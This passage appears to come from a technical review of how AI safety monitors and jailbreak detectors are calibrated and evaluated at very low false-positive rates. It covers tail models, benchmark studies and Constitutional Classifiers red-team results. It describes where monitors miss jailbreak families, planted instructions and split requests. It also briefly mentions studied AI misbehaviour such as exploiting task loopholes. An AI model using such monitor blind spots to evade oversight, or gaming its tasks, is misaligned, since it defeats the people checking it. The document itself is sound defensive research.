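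The shape determines how quickly very high scores become rare. A positive shape gives a heavy tail, in which extreme scores continue to occur. A shape of zero gives an exponential tail, in which raising the score by σ divides the amount of traffic above it by about 2.7. A negative shape gives a tail that ends at a finite score, u + σ/|ξ|. The table gives the distance from u to the alarm threshold, in units of σ, when u marks the top 1% of benign scores.

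| Target FPR | ξ = −0.2 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 0.01% | 3.0 | 4.6 | 7.6 |
| 0.001% | 3.7 | 6.9 | 14.9 |

At 0.1% the three shapes give fairly similar thresholds, but at 0.001% the highest is four times as far from u as the lowest.

A negative fitted shape gives the curve an endpoint, above which scores have zero probability. With ξ = −0.2, the endpoint is 5σ above u, although 200 excesses cannot show that higher benign scores never occur. *permApprox* (Peschel, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in permutation tests, where a fitted endpoint below the observed result produces an impossible p-value of zero. It forces the endpoint to lie beyond the observed result by a safety margin. An operator could likewise force the endpoint beyond the highest benign score in any available dataset.

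### How precisely 200 excesses fix the threshold

The top 1% of 20,000 scores gives 200 excesses. According to Belzile and Davison, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the shape ξ has a variance of about (1 + ξ)²/n for n excesses. If the true shape is zero, the standard error is therefore 0.07 and the 95% margin is about ±0.14. This margin is too wide to distinguish an exponential tail from a slightly heavy or slightly bounded one, and the table shows how much that difference changes the threshold. The error in the threshold is somewhat smaller than the table suggests, because a fit that overestimates the shape tends to underestimate the scale.

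The equal-spread monitor from the earlier sections, whose benign scores follow a normal distribution, catches 21% of harmful cases at an FPR of 0.01%. If the operator sets the threshold at the second-highest of 20,000 benign scores, the true FPR has a 95% range of 0.001% to 0.028%, and recall ranges from 9% to 29%. With a Pareto fit to the top 200 scores, the standard large-sample formulas give an FPR of about 0.003% to 0.027% and a recall of 14% to 29%. The fit makes the estimates more precise by about as much as doubling the benign data would.

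Extrapolating ten times further is much less reliable. For a target FPR of 0.001%, a threshold estimated from the same 200 excesses could have a true FPR roughly ten times the target. Its recall could be anywhere from about 3% to 21%, compared with 9% at an FPR of exactly 0.001%.

Fixing the shape at zero, which makes the tail exponential, removes the largest source of sampling error but introduces bias if the true shape is different. If the true shape were 0.2, an exponential fit to the top 1% would give an FPR of 0.022% when the target is 0.01%. If it were −0.2, the FPR would be 0.0007%, and the monitor would lose recall for no benefit.

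### Choosing the cut-off

A high cut-off leaves few scores above it, so the estimates vary a lot from sample to sample. A low cut-off includes ordinary scores whose distribution may not resemble the tail, which can bias the extrapolation. Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 procedures for choosing the cut-off and found none entirely satisfactory. They doubt that a correct cut-off exists, because in most data the ordinary scores merge gradually into the tail.

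Their main simulation resembles a monitor operator's problem. They drew 2,000 values from each of 16 distributions and estimated the value that only 0.1% exceed, which again leaves about two observations beyond the target. The cut-off that gave the most accurate estimate usually kept the top 10% to 13% of the data, or 200 to 260 values. Many automatic procedures chose the lowest cut-off available, which kept the top 20%.

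They also measured the bias alone by fitting to a million excesses from eleven of the distributions. The estimate was within 0.5% of the true value for all eleven when the cut-off was at the top 1%, but up to 11% off when it was at the top 20%. Sampling error was therefore usually a bigger problem than bias for these smooth distributions.

Normal scores behave in the same way. Their tail shape approaches zero in theory, but so slowly that Belzile and Davison got a fitted shape of −0.088 for the top 1% even with ten million excesses. For the equal-spread monitor, using that fitted shape would put the threshold in almost exactly the right place. Using the theoretical limit of zero would halve the FPR and lower recall from 21% to 16%. Moving the cut-off down to the top 5% gives five times as many excesses, but narrows the recall range only from 14–29% to 16–28%, because the curve then has to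 extend further.

The choice of estimator can matter more than the choice of cut-off. On 139 summers of rainfall data from Padova, the procedures that fitted a generalised Pareto distribution estimated the wettest day in a century at 108 to 125 mm. Most of the others relied on Hill's estimator, which assumes a heavy tail, and their estimates ranged from 48 to 348 mm. Monitor scores often have light or bounded tails, so a method that assumes a heavy tail is a poor choice.

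Ignoring correlation between neighbouring values also made the estimated extremes much too high on average in Belzile and Davison's simulations. In a monitor, this error would lower recall. The traditional remedy is to keep only the highest value in each cluster. For an agent monitor, this means calibrating on whole sessions, as described earlier.

### Tests on classifiers

The closest published test comes from medicine. In *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity*, Pugh, Fosdick and colleagues (2024) set thresholds for COVID-19 antibody tests with a target FPR of 0.5%. They compared an exponential tail (shape fixed at zero), fitted to the top 5% or 10% of negative samples, with the empirical quantile and with normal and lognormal fits to all the negatives. On one test, recall was 63% at the lognormal threshold and 27% at the tail-model threshold. Pugh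 and colleagues describe the two specificities, 97.8% and 99.3% respectively, as similar, but they correspond to FPRs of 2.2% and 0.7%. The lognormal threshold got its higher recall by exceeding the target FPR more than fourfold.

They also drew 10,000 simulated datasets with 50 or 200 negatives, so that on average at most one negative exceeded the correct threshold. All methods set the threshold too low on average. In the simulation modelled on the first test, with 200 negatives, the average error was 0.02 units for the tail models, 0.37 for the empirical quantile and 1.70 for the normal fit. In the simulation modelled on the second test, whose negatives had a sparser upper tail, the tail model fitted to the top 10% did worse than the empirical quantile (an average error of 2.97 against 1.77), but the one fitted to the top 5% did better (1.35). At a target FPR of 5%, where the data were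 adequate, the tail model had no consistent advantage.

*Extreme Binary Classification* (Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen, 2026) studies error-rate targets below 1/N, where N is the number of examples in the class whose errors must be rare. In its applications, such as cancer screening, those errors are missed positives. To apply this to an AI monitor, we swap the labels. The class whose errors must be rare is then benign traffic, its error rate is the FPR, and the correctly identified members of the other class are the attacks the monitor catches.

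Their method sets the threshold by adding a margin to the most extreme score in the protected class. They estimate the margin from the √N most extreme scores, after testing whether the tail looks exponential or bounded. If it looks bounded, they set the threshold at the estimated endpoint. They assume the tail is not heavy, because a heavy tail would make the margin too large to be useful.

On a dataset of Brazilian public employees with 428 protected cases, thresholds at the observed extremes gave, in the swapped terms, an FPR of about 1.9% and a recall of 2.9%. Adding the margins lowered these to about 0.1% and 1.4%. On credit-card fraud data, a rank-based method had an FPR of 0.7% and a recall of 21%, compared with 0.2% and 9% for the best tail-based variant. The margins made errors rarer but cut recall by half or more. It is much harder to know whether the rates fell below 1/N, because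 all ten repetitions reused the same 428 protected cases, and even zero errors in 428 cases would show only that the rate is below 0.7%.

*Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (Asadi, 2026) mainly proposes a statistic for detecting drift, but it also tests peaks-over-threshold on the anomaly scores of single cases. The table gives the FPR on held-out normal data for seven public datasets.

| Dataset (number of features) | Target 1% | Target 0.1% |
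|---|---|---|
| KDD-http (3) | 0.96% | 0.01% |
| KDD-smtp (3) | 1.06% | 0.07% |
| Mammography (6) | 1.08% | 0.16% |
| Shuttle (9) | 1.14% | 0.09% |
| Pendigits (16) | 1.12% | 0.16% |
| Satellite (36) | 1.78% | 0.38% |
| Optdigits (64) | 4.13% | 1.21% |

Asadi attributes the overshoot on the last two datasets to the difficulty of modelling data with many features. The tail fit may not be at fault, because Asadi set the thresholds using scores on the detector's own training data, which tends to make them too low. A separate calibration set would probably have removed much of the error. The experiment also did not test targets below 1/N, so it provides little evidence about extrapolating past the highest score. On Pendigits, the detector had an AUROC of 0.97 but caught only 1% of anomalies at the 0.1% target.

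### Extrapolating the whole ROC curve

A tail model for benign scores only sets the threshold. The tester still measures recall by counting the harmful cases above it. The binormal model, introduced earlier to compare monitors with equal AUROC, extrapolates recall as well. If both sets of scores are normal, perhaps after a transformation that preserves their order, the ROC curve becomes a straight line when both rates are converted to normal quantiles:

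Φ⁻¹(recall) = (μ + Φ⁻¹(FPR)) / σ

Here μ and σ are again the mean and standard deviation of the harmful scores. A tester can fit the line at FPRs with plenty of data and extend it to lower FPRs.

If the assumption holds, the estimate is much more precise. Fitting one normal distribution to the equal-spread monitor's scores on 200 harmful cases and another to its scores on 20,000 benign cases gives an estimated recall of 21% at 0.01% FPR, with a margin of about ±5 percentage points. That margin includes sampling error in the harmful cases, which the ranges given above for the other two methods leave out.

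The result is much more sensitive to sampling error if the tester uses only a few points of the curve. Suppose the tester measures a recall of 90% at 5% FPR and 72% at 1%. The line through these points gives a recall of 20% at 0.01%. With 200 harmful cases, sampling error could easily have changed the measured recall at 1% to 68% or 76%, and the line would then give 12% or 32%.

Using all the scores reduces this sampling error, but the fit then depends mostly on ordinary cases, which may provide little information about the tail. In the antibody data, for example, the normal fit to all the negatives had a measured FPR of about 3% against a target of 0.5%. Harmful scores can also depart from the assumed distribution, for example when many attacks share a template. The binormal model seems useful for smoothing a curve between measured points and for planning the size of a test, but it is weak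 evidence of recall at an FPR a hundred times lower than any measured.

### Why monitor scores can break a tail model

Many monitors output a probability, which cannot exceed 1, so the highest scores cluster just below 1. A tail model fitted to these probabilities can therefore give a different threshold from one fitted to the same monitor's raw scores. If the raw score (the log-odds) has an exponential tail with scale s, the probability has a bounded tail with shape −s. The usual large-sample theory for maximum likelihood requires a shape above −0.5, so it does not apply to the probabilities when s = 1. Fitting the raw score avoids this problem. The rank method selects the same cases on either scale, so the operator does not have to choose between them.

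Coarse scores are worse because the tail may contain too few distinct values to determine a curve. If a prompted model rates suspicion from 0 to 10, the top 1% of benign cases may all score 9 or 10. The fitted threshold could then be 10.6, which no case can reach. Belzile and Davison found that rounding had little effect in their simulations, but their rounded data still had a hundred possible levels between zero and the 90th percentile. They suggest treating each rounded value as an interval when fitting, which is sensible for scores from 0 to 100 but would not solve the problem for scores from 0 to 10.

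The most serious problem for tail models is a small group of unusual benign users. Benign traffic is almost by definition a mixture of populations. Guggilam, Zaidi and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Anomaly Detection Using Extreme Value Theory*, note that extreme value theory is well understood for a single score with a single-peaked distribution, but that mixtures of several populations remain difficult. Gruffaz and colleagues give the same warning about their own method.

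Suppose that 0.005% of harmless cases come from people testing the monitor's defences, and that these cases all score far above the rest. A sample of 20,000 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. The sampled scores would then fit a smooth curve very well, but a threshold set for an FPR of 0.001% would have a true FPR of about 0.006%, six times the target. No check of the fit could reveal the error, because the cases responsible are not in the sample. If a few of them do appear, they can raise the fitted shape parameter and make the threshold far higher than the remaining traffic requires.

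### Whether to extrapolate

Rank methods assume only that cases are independent and come from the same traffic, but they give no threshold when there are too few cases. Gruffaz and colleagues see this as a limitation to overcome, though they accept that doing so requires stronger assumptions. When the target false-positive rate is far below 1/N, a threshold set at the highest of N benign scores meets the target with a confidence of only about N times the target. For 20,000 cases and a target of 0.001%, the confidence is 18%.

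Tail models cannot offer the same kind of guarantee. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, fit a generalised Pareto distribution to calibration scores so that conformal prediction can reach error rates too low to estimate from the sample alone. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes the resulting coverage as asymptotic and subject to assumptions. The error rate approaches its target as the data grow, if the tail is regular enough, but there is no guaranteed bound on the error for a finite sample.

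By the rule of three, an operator with 20,000 cases can be 95% confident of having seen at least one member of any group that makes up at least 0.015% of traffic. Smaller groups may be missing altogether. A tail model for a 0.01% budget is therefore already slightly beyond what the data can check, and one for 0.001% depends almost entirely on the assumption that no such group exists, which is less reasonable for chatbot users than for daily rainfall.

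Extrapolation saves little data in the range where it is fairly safe. If the operator of the equal-spread monitor allows for sampling error by setting the threshold at the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval from the Pareto fit, recall with 20,000 cases would typically be about 15%. The rank method can certify the same 0.01% false-positive budget with 30,000 cases, at a recall of about 14%, without assuming anything about the tail. A large service can collect the extra 10,000 cases within minutes.

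Tail models are more useful when benign cases are scarce, as they can be before launch, or when a team needs a rough ranking of several monitors. The operator can first test the method on a less extreme target. With 20,000 benign cases, for example, the operator can fit the model to 2,000 chosen at random and use it to set a threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate. The other 18,000 cases should produce about 18 false alarms. A count of 60 would be a good reason to distrust the same method at 0.01%. A count near 18 is mildly reassuring, but it cannot rule out a group of benign cases too rare to appear among the 20,000.

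## Benchmark experiments with thresholds fixed before the test

A monitor's operator has to set the threshold before seeing the cases it will be used on. Many benchmark papers instead choose it from the benign scores in the test itself, so the false-positive rate (FPR) always comes out as planned. Two studies from late 2026 set thresholds on separate benign data and then measured both error rates on new cases. Some of their monitors had an AUROC above 0.9 but caught few or none of the harmful cases at a 5% FPR budget, and some raised several times as many false alarms as intended.

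### Certified thresholds in four settings

Gao tested monitors at FPR budgets of 5% and 10%. Some took a model's activations as input, some took the text, and some combined the two. Gao certified each threshold at 95% confidence by the rank method described earlier and kept it fixed during the test.

In one setting, the monitor had to recognise high-stakes requests. In another, it had to predict whether a model would refuse a request before the model wrote anything. The other two settings involved agents. AgentDojo is a public test suite that plants malicious instructions in the data an agent reads, and the monitor had to predict whether the agent would carry them out. In ST-WebAgentBench, an agent works in customer-management software, and the monitor had to predict whether the agent's task would fail.

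The table gives the recall in each setting, with the FPR measured on the test cases in brackets.

| Setting | Input to the monitor | Benign calibration cases | AUROC | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | Text and activations | 69 | 0.957 | 64% (0.7%) | 74% (2.3%) |
| Refusals | Text and activations | 372 | 0.935 | 72% (2.4%) | 78% (9.1%) |
| AgentDojo | Activations at the last token | 100 | 0.803 | 5% (0%) | 53% (18.7%) |
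| AgentDojo | Activations averaged over the request | 100 | 0.922 | 0% (0%) | 11% (0%) |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Activations at one layer | 23 | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

Gao decided in advance that a useful monitor should have a recall of at least 80% at both budgets, and none did. That bar is a matter of judgement, and an operator with other defences might accept 64%. But none of the AgentDojo monitors came close to that at the 5% budget. The monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of 38 harmful cases, which puts its true recall below about 8% with 95% confidence. Its AUROC compares single attempts by the agent, while the threshold applies to the highest-scoring attempt in each case, so the two numbers do not measure quite the same task.

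None of the four settings had enough calibration cases to certify a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Even the 372 cases for refusals are too few to certify a rate below 0.8%.

### Too little data, poor separation or failure to transfer

A monitor can do badly at a low FPR because its calibration set is too small, because too few harmful cases score above the highest benign ones, or because new benign cases differ from the calibration cases. Gao separates these causes because they call for different remedies. Collecting more benign cases from the same source addresses only the first cause.

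The ST-WebAgentBench experiment, mentioned earlier, had only 23 calibration cases, which were too few for any threshold. Even a 10% false-positive budget requires 29. The shortage was easy to overlook because the test runs alone contained 2,237 browser actions, but Gao counted all runs of one type of task as a single case because they are closely related. Without a threshold there were no alarms, and it would be a mistake to report this as an FPR of zero.

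The small calibration set also reduced the high-stakes monitor's recall. With 69 cases and a 5% budget, Gao could certify only the highest benign score as a threshold, which has an average true FPR of 1.4%. The threshold for the 10% budget had a measured FPR of 2.3% and a recall of 74%. A larger calibration set would therefore probably have raised recall at the 5% budget from 64% to at least 74%.

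For refusals, the main problem was poor separation between positive and negative cases. Letting the FPR rise from 2.4% to 9.1% raised recall only from 72% to 78%, so on these test cases no threshold with an FPR of 5% or less could achieve more than 78% recall. About a fifth of the test requests had also appeared in the training data, but removing them changed recall by less than two percentage points.

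With its threshold set for a 10% false-positive budget, the last-token monitor flagged 14 of 75 benign AgentDojo test cases, or 18.7%. Gao calculated that the chance of 14 or more alarms would be 0.17% if the calibration and test cases were independent draws from the same population, and concluded that they came from different populations.

Clustering by task could explain part of this result. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks, and Gao's 583 cases combine these tasks with different planted instructions, about six per task. All cases from one task went into the same split, so the 100 calibration cases probably came from around twenty tasks. If cases from the same task get similar scores, the effective sample size is well below 100, and an overshoot of this size is less surprising. An operator would still have had nearly twice as many false alarms as planned.

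The definition of a case also made a large difference. Gao had the agent attempt each AgentDojo case ten times. A case counted as a false alarm if any harmless attempt scored above the threshold, and as caught if any harmful attempt did. With one attempt per case, the text-based monitor caught 5 of 14 harmful cases at the 5% budget. With ten attempts it caught 2 of 38, probably because ten harmless attempts are more likely than one to include a high score, which raises the threshold. When Gao analysed each of the ten attempts separately, this monitor's recall at the 10% budget ranged from 5% to 94%.

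### Thresholds set on curated prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues studied failure to transfer more directly. They tested four jailbreak detectors that use a model's internal signals and a baseline that uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. They ran all five on four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters, using twelve families of published jailbreak prompts.

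The paper's main detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmful, to find unusual patterns. GradSafe compares gradients, the changes to the model's parameters that a prompt would produce in training. HiddenDetect checks the activations for signs of refusal. The fourth detector is a linear probe.

Thresholds were first set for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. MTK's FPR was close to 5% on other Dolly prompts, but on 500 prompts that real users had sent to a chatbot, it was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. The linear probe, GradSafe and the perplexity baseline also exceeded 5% on these prompts for all four models, and HiddenDetect did for three. On a second collection of real-user prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%.

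A threshold based on 200 prompts is imprecise, but Tehabsim and colleagues estimate that chance would rarely produce a measured FPR above about 9%. When they calibrated MTK on 200 real-user prompts instead of 200 Dolly prompts, its FPR was lower. The source of the prompts therefore mattered, and a larger Dolly sample would not have solved the problem. For MTK and the probe, part of the reason may be that Dolly also supplied some of their benign reference prompts. The calibration prompts were different, but prompts from the same source as the reference prompts can still get unusually low scores. This cannot explain the perplexity baseline's overshoot, because that baseline uses no reference prompts.

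The low thresholds also made the detectors look much better at catching attacks. On Llama-2, MTK's average recall across attack families was 97% with the Dolly threshold and 57% with a threshold set on real-user prompts. On Vicuna, the probe's average fell from 77% to 40%. A paper that calibrated on curated prompts and reported only recall would have given the higher figures.

The next table gives the results with thresholds set on real-user prompts. Each range covers the four chat models, and recall is the average over the twelve families.

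| Detector | AUROC | Recall at a 5% budget | Recall at a 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.91 to 0.96 | 55% to 74% | 13% to 37% |
| GradSafe | 0.79 to 0.95 | 35% to 70% | 18% to 22% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.59 to 0.93 | 9% to 53% | 1% to 27% |
| Linear probe | 0.88 to 0.95 | 40% to 71% | 19% to 42% |
| Perplexity | 0.52 to 0.60 | 12% to 25% | 9% to 17% |

No detector averaged more than 42% recall at the 1% false-positive budget. MTK's highest AUROC was 0.962, on Llama-3, where its recall at the 1% budget was 17%. Its best recall, 37% on Vicuna, came with a measured FPR of 2%, twice the budget. That FPR is a rough estimate because it is based on ten false alarms in 500 prompts.

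### Recall by attack family

Averages over families don't show how much recall varies between them. At the 5% budget on Llama-3, MTK caught 96% of one family and 0.2% of another (1 prompt out of 500). The AUROC for the second family was 0.918, which would correspond to a recall of about 63% at that budget if its scores and the benign scores were normally distributed with equal spread.

This is also the family whose recall on Llama-2 jumped from 11% to 100% as the FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, a difference of only eleven benign prompts out of 500. An operator who calibrated on another sample of user prompts might get a very different recall.

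Such gaps were common. Tehabsim and colleagues looked for families of at least 50 prompts on which a detector had an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a recall below 20% at the 5% budget, and found at least one for 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model. The perplexity baseline had by far the lowest average AUROC, so an operator choosing by that average would discard it. Yet it was the best detector for the family that MTK missed on Llama-3, catching every prompt in it on three of the four models, even at the 1% budget.

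Recall also depended on which reference prompts MTK used. When Tehabsim and colleagues kept the test prompts fixed and drew new reference sets at random, recall on that family ranged from 0% to 100% on Mistral. The random seeds in MTK's published code were also unusually favourable. Among 50 seeds, the published one gave the highest average AUROC on three models and the second highest on the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues do not speculate about why. Someone who runs the code with another seed should expect somewhat worse results.

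Adding examples of a missed family can raise recall on that family but lower it on others. When the researchers replaced 200 of the harmful reference prompts with prompts resembling the missed family and recalibrated, recall on that family rose from 0.2% to 100% on Llama-3, while average recall on the other eleven families fell from 79% to between 73% and 76%. On Mistral, the same change lowered recall on the targeted family, and the average for the others dropped from 47% to between 10% and 14%. A team that changes a detector this way therefore has to measure recall on every family again.

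### The false-positive rates at which studies report recall

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reports recall at a 10% FPR for monitors that read transcripts of agents at work. Some of the attacks split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, and others plant instructions in data the agent reads. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 22 language models whether an AI system had misbehaved in *AutoMonitor-Bench*. The models answered yes or no, so each has a single FPR, which the researchers did not choose.

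The last two columns of the table show what each benign test set could reveal about an FPR of 0.1% if its cases were independent.

| Study | FPR at which it reports recall | Benign test cases | False alarms expected at 0.1% | Upper bound on FPR if there are none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao | 5% and 10% | 75 to about 490 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 3.9% to 0.6% |
| Tehabsim and colleagues | 1% and 5% | 500 | 0.5 | 0.6% |
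| Akinrele and Gowda | 1%, 5% and 10% | 40 to 1,993 | 0.04 to 2 | 7.2% to 0.15% |
| Pramod and colleagues | 10% | 583 and 947 | 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.5% and 0.3% |
| Yang and colleagues | Not fixed | 1,505 | 1.5 | 0.2% |

None of these sets is large enough to certify an FPR of 0.1%. If a monitor flagged none of 500 benign prompts, the tester could conclude only that its FPR is below 0.6%.

The effective sample sizes are even smaller. The 947 benign transcripts of planted instructions in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark come from AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, about ten per task. If the within-task correlation were 0.2, they would provide about as much information as 340 independent cases.

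Some of the test sets are small even for measuring recall at a 1% FPR. Akinrele and Gowda read this recall off each test set's own ROC curve. With 384 benign prompts, a 1% FPR allows three false alarms, and the true FPR at the resulting threshold could be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%.

Recall at a false-positive rate of 10% or even 1% is also a poor substitute for recall at 0.1%, because recall can fall steeply between those rates. Ant Group built a monitor for dangerous medical advice on its SingProbe system, chose thresholds on one set of responses and applied them unchanged to another. Recall was 52% at a 10% false-positive budget, 32% at 5% and 12% at 1%. Extending these three points with the binormal model would give a recall of about 2% at 0.1%, although such an extrapolation is weak evidence, as the earlier section explained.

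The developers also report a precision of 97% at the 1% false-positive budget, but their figures imply that about 70% of the test responses were harmful. If one in a thousand responses were harmful, precision would be about 1%.

A few studies have used more data or lower false-positive rates. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* used 10,000 calibration messages, which would have been enough to certify a threshold at 0.1%. Constitutional Classifiers++, the jailbreak defence mentioned earlier, has results at 0.1%, below the usual false-positive budget.

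### SingProbe's rates below 0.1%

*SingProbe Technical Report* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports FPRs far below those in the table. SingProbe is a probe that scores each token as a model writes, and the highest token score is the response's score. When two models answered questions from five harmless datasets, the probe flagged an average of 0.01% of the larger model's responses and 0.04% of the smaller one's.

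These are averages of five rates, one per dataset, and three of the datasets consist of mathematics problems or programming exercises. Those contain little that a probe for unsafe content would be expected to flag, and SingProbe flagged essentially none of them. Nearly all of its false alarms came from Dolly, which has about 15,000 everyday instructions and questions. On Dolly the rates were 0.07% for the larger model and 0.14% for the smaller one. Averaging the larger model's 0.07% with four rates of about zero gives 0.01%.

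A rate of 0.07% on 15,000 cases is about ten false alarms, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.03% to 0.12%. For the smaller model, about 21 false alarms give an interval of 0.09% to 0.21%. The data therefore show that the FPR on Dolly is around 0.1%, which no study in the table could do, but they do not show that it is 0.01%. For the smaller model, pooling all the responses gives a rate of 0.07%, compared with 0.04% from averaging the five rates.

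Cui and colleagues call the rates "apparent" because nobody checked every question and response for safety. Some of the flagged responses may have been unsafe, in which case the true FPR would be slightly lower.

The choice of benign data probably matters more. Dolly is the curated collection on which Tehabsim and colleagues set their thresholds, which then produced two to five times as many false alarms as intended on prompts from real users. Their detectors classified prompts, whereas SingProbe classifies responses, so the same ratio may not apply. If it did, the larger model's false-positive rate on real traffic would be between about 0.15% and 0.4%.

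The report does not give recall and these FPRs for the same test. For the larger model, SingProbe had an average F1 of 0.87 on eight benchmarks of unsafe responses. Precision cannot exceed 100%, so this implies an average recall of at least 77%. The two results cannot be combined into a recall of 77% at an FPR of 0.01%, because the benign responses in safety benchmarks often deal with sensitive subjects. A threshold that flags almost no answers to mathematics problems could flag many of these responses.

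The test also cannot rank the alternative probes. Cui and colleagues trained three other probes on the same data with different methods, and all three had the same average response FPR of 0.01%. On Dolly, the four probes' rates ranged from 0.03% to 0.07%, a difference of about five or six false alarms.

### What a benchmark can tell an operator

Benchmarks are most reliable for comparing monitors on the same cases. In Gao's test on refusals, adding activations to the text-based monitor raised recall at the 5% budget by 10.6 percentage points (95% interval 7.5 to 13.9). The combined monitor also had about half as many false alarms, so a looser threshold cannot explain the gain. Some differences are so large that the benchmark's details matter little. Pramod and colleagues found that monitors asked to judge the agent's actions had an AUROC of 0.99 on planted instructions, while those asked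 to judge the conversation's content had 0.52, about the same as guessing.

Among the 22 models that Yang and colleagues tested, those that missed fewer cases of misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation between the two error rates was −0.54). Some of the apparent differences in skill are therefore differences in how readily the models flag behaviour. One model is clearly better than another only if both of its error rates are lower.

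A benchmark can also expose attacks that a monitor misses, and these misses are more informative than its successes. If a detector misses 499 of 500 published jailbreak prompts of one kind, an operator has good reason to expect it to miss nearly all such prompts in use. Yang and colleagues found that detection also varied by type of misbehaviour. Their monitors often missed answers swayed by a user's hints but caught a larger share of open violations of safety rules.

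Recall can still overstate how useful an alarm is if the test counts alarms raised at any time. Pramod and colleagues therefore also measured recall by counting only attacks where the first alarm came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attack. This window was typically ten messages long for split requests and two for planted instructions. On split requests, all the monitors they tested were poor at raising the first alarm within the window, including those with a high AUROC. Recall within the window is the relevant measure for a monitor meant to block attacks.

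An FPR measured on a benchmark is weak evidence of the FPR on live traffic, because benchmarks include benign cases for contrast with the harmful ones. In Pramod and colleagues' test of planted instructions, every benign transcript contains an attack that the agent refused to carry out. Yang and colleagues matched each case of misbehaviour with a harmless response to the same task. Such cases are probably harder for a monitor to classify than ordinary traffic, while mathematics problems are easier. An operator cannot correct for these differences without monitor scores on real users' traffic.

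These tests also don't measure recall against new kinds of attack. Akinrele and Gowda trained detectors on one group of public datasets and tested them on others. At a 1% FPR, one detector's recall fell from 74% on familiar sources to 34% on harmful requests from a new source. Yang and colleagues trained a small model to recognise insecure code. Its miss rate on insecure code fell from 59% to zero, but it then missed 86% of programming solutions that exploited loopholes in the task.

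The usual confidence intervals do not account for this problem. MTK's average recall of 57% on Llama-2 comes from 3,272 prompts, so the margin of error for those twelve families is only about ±3 percentage points. To predict the average for unseen families, a tester would have to treat the twelve families as the sample. The margin would then be about ±20 points, because recall varied so much between families. Even that margin is too narrow, because three of the twelve are versions of one technique and attackers do not choose new methods at random.

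## What deployed monitors report, and how recall can be estimated on live traffic

A deployed monitor handles far more benign cases than any benchmark contains, so its operator can measure the false-positive rate (FPR) quite precisely by reviewing alarms. Recall is much harder to measure because live traffic is unlabeled, so nobody knows how many harmful cases the monitor missed. Companies therefore tend to publish the share of live traffic that a monitor flags and, from a separate sample, its results against people who try to get past it.

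### Constitutional Classifiers in production

Constitutional Classifiers, which stop Anthropic's models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, probably have the fullest public record of any deployed monitor. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 extra refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. The increase was not statistically significant.

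The 95% interval around the 0.38-point increase in refusals depends on how often Claude refuses without the classifiers. If Claude alone refused 2% of 5,000 conversations, and the comparison used another 5,000 with the classifiers on, the interval would be about −0.2 to +1.0 points. Most of that uncertainty comes from Claude's ordinary refusals. If the classifiers had instead run on 5,000 logged conversations and flagged 19, the 95% interval for their flag rate would be 0.23% to 0.59%.

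Cunningham and colleagues later compared four systems. The first two were the earlier design and a single classifier that reads question and answer together. They set the thresholds of both to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The third was a two-stage cascade, where they applied this setting to the second stage on its own. The final system, which combines a probe with a classifier, ran on a month of live traffic from December 2025 as a shadow deployment, meaning the operator recorded its alarms without acting on them.

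Red-teamers, who test a system by trying to break it, also attacked all four. The researchers counted a vulnerability as high-risk if a single method got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table adds exact Poisson intervals, which suit counts of rare, independent events.

| System | Production traffic flagged | Vulnerabilities found | Rate per million attempts | 95% interval |
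|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 19 | 10 to 32 |
| Single classifier | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 9 | 1 to 32 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 9 | 3 to 21 |
| Final system | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 5 | 0.1 to 28 |

The three systems with a 0.1% setting flagged less than 0.1% of production traffic. By contrast, the jailbreak detectors in the previous section, which were calibrated on curated prompts, flagged more real-user prompts than intended. WildChat consists of real conversations and should resemble production traffic much more closely than curated prompts do, but the rates still differ by a factor of up to almost three. Flagging less than intended lowers recall. The equal-spread monitor from earlier sections would catch 43% of harmful cases at an FPR of 0.1% and 32% at 0.036%.

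Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. The new design probably explains little of that drop, because their own version of the earlier design flagged only 0.073% of production traffic. The 0.38% is also a difference between two refusal rates and has a wide uncertainty interval, while the 0.05% comes from counting flags directly. If the shadow deployment covered even a million exchanges, sampling error would put the flag rate between 0.046% and 0.055%.

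None of the differences in the red-team results is statistically significant. The earlier design's vulnerability rate is almost four times the final system's, but an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.3, and comparing the earlier design with the cascade gives about 0.2. Comparing it with the three newer systems pooled, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, gives about 0.09, so there is some evidence that the newer systems are more robust as a group. The tests treat attempts as independent, although one red-teamer may send thousands of related attempts while refining a single method. The guarded models also differed between systems, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards before testing the cascade.

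A count of zero can also be weak evidence. Before Anthropic published its 2025 results, 183 people spent two months attacking a prototype, and none found a single method that worked on all ten forbidden questions. By the rule of three, the success rate among such participants could still be as high as about 1.6%.

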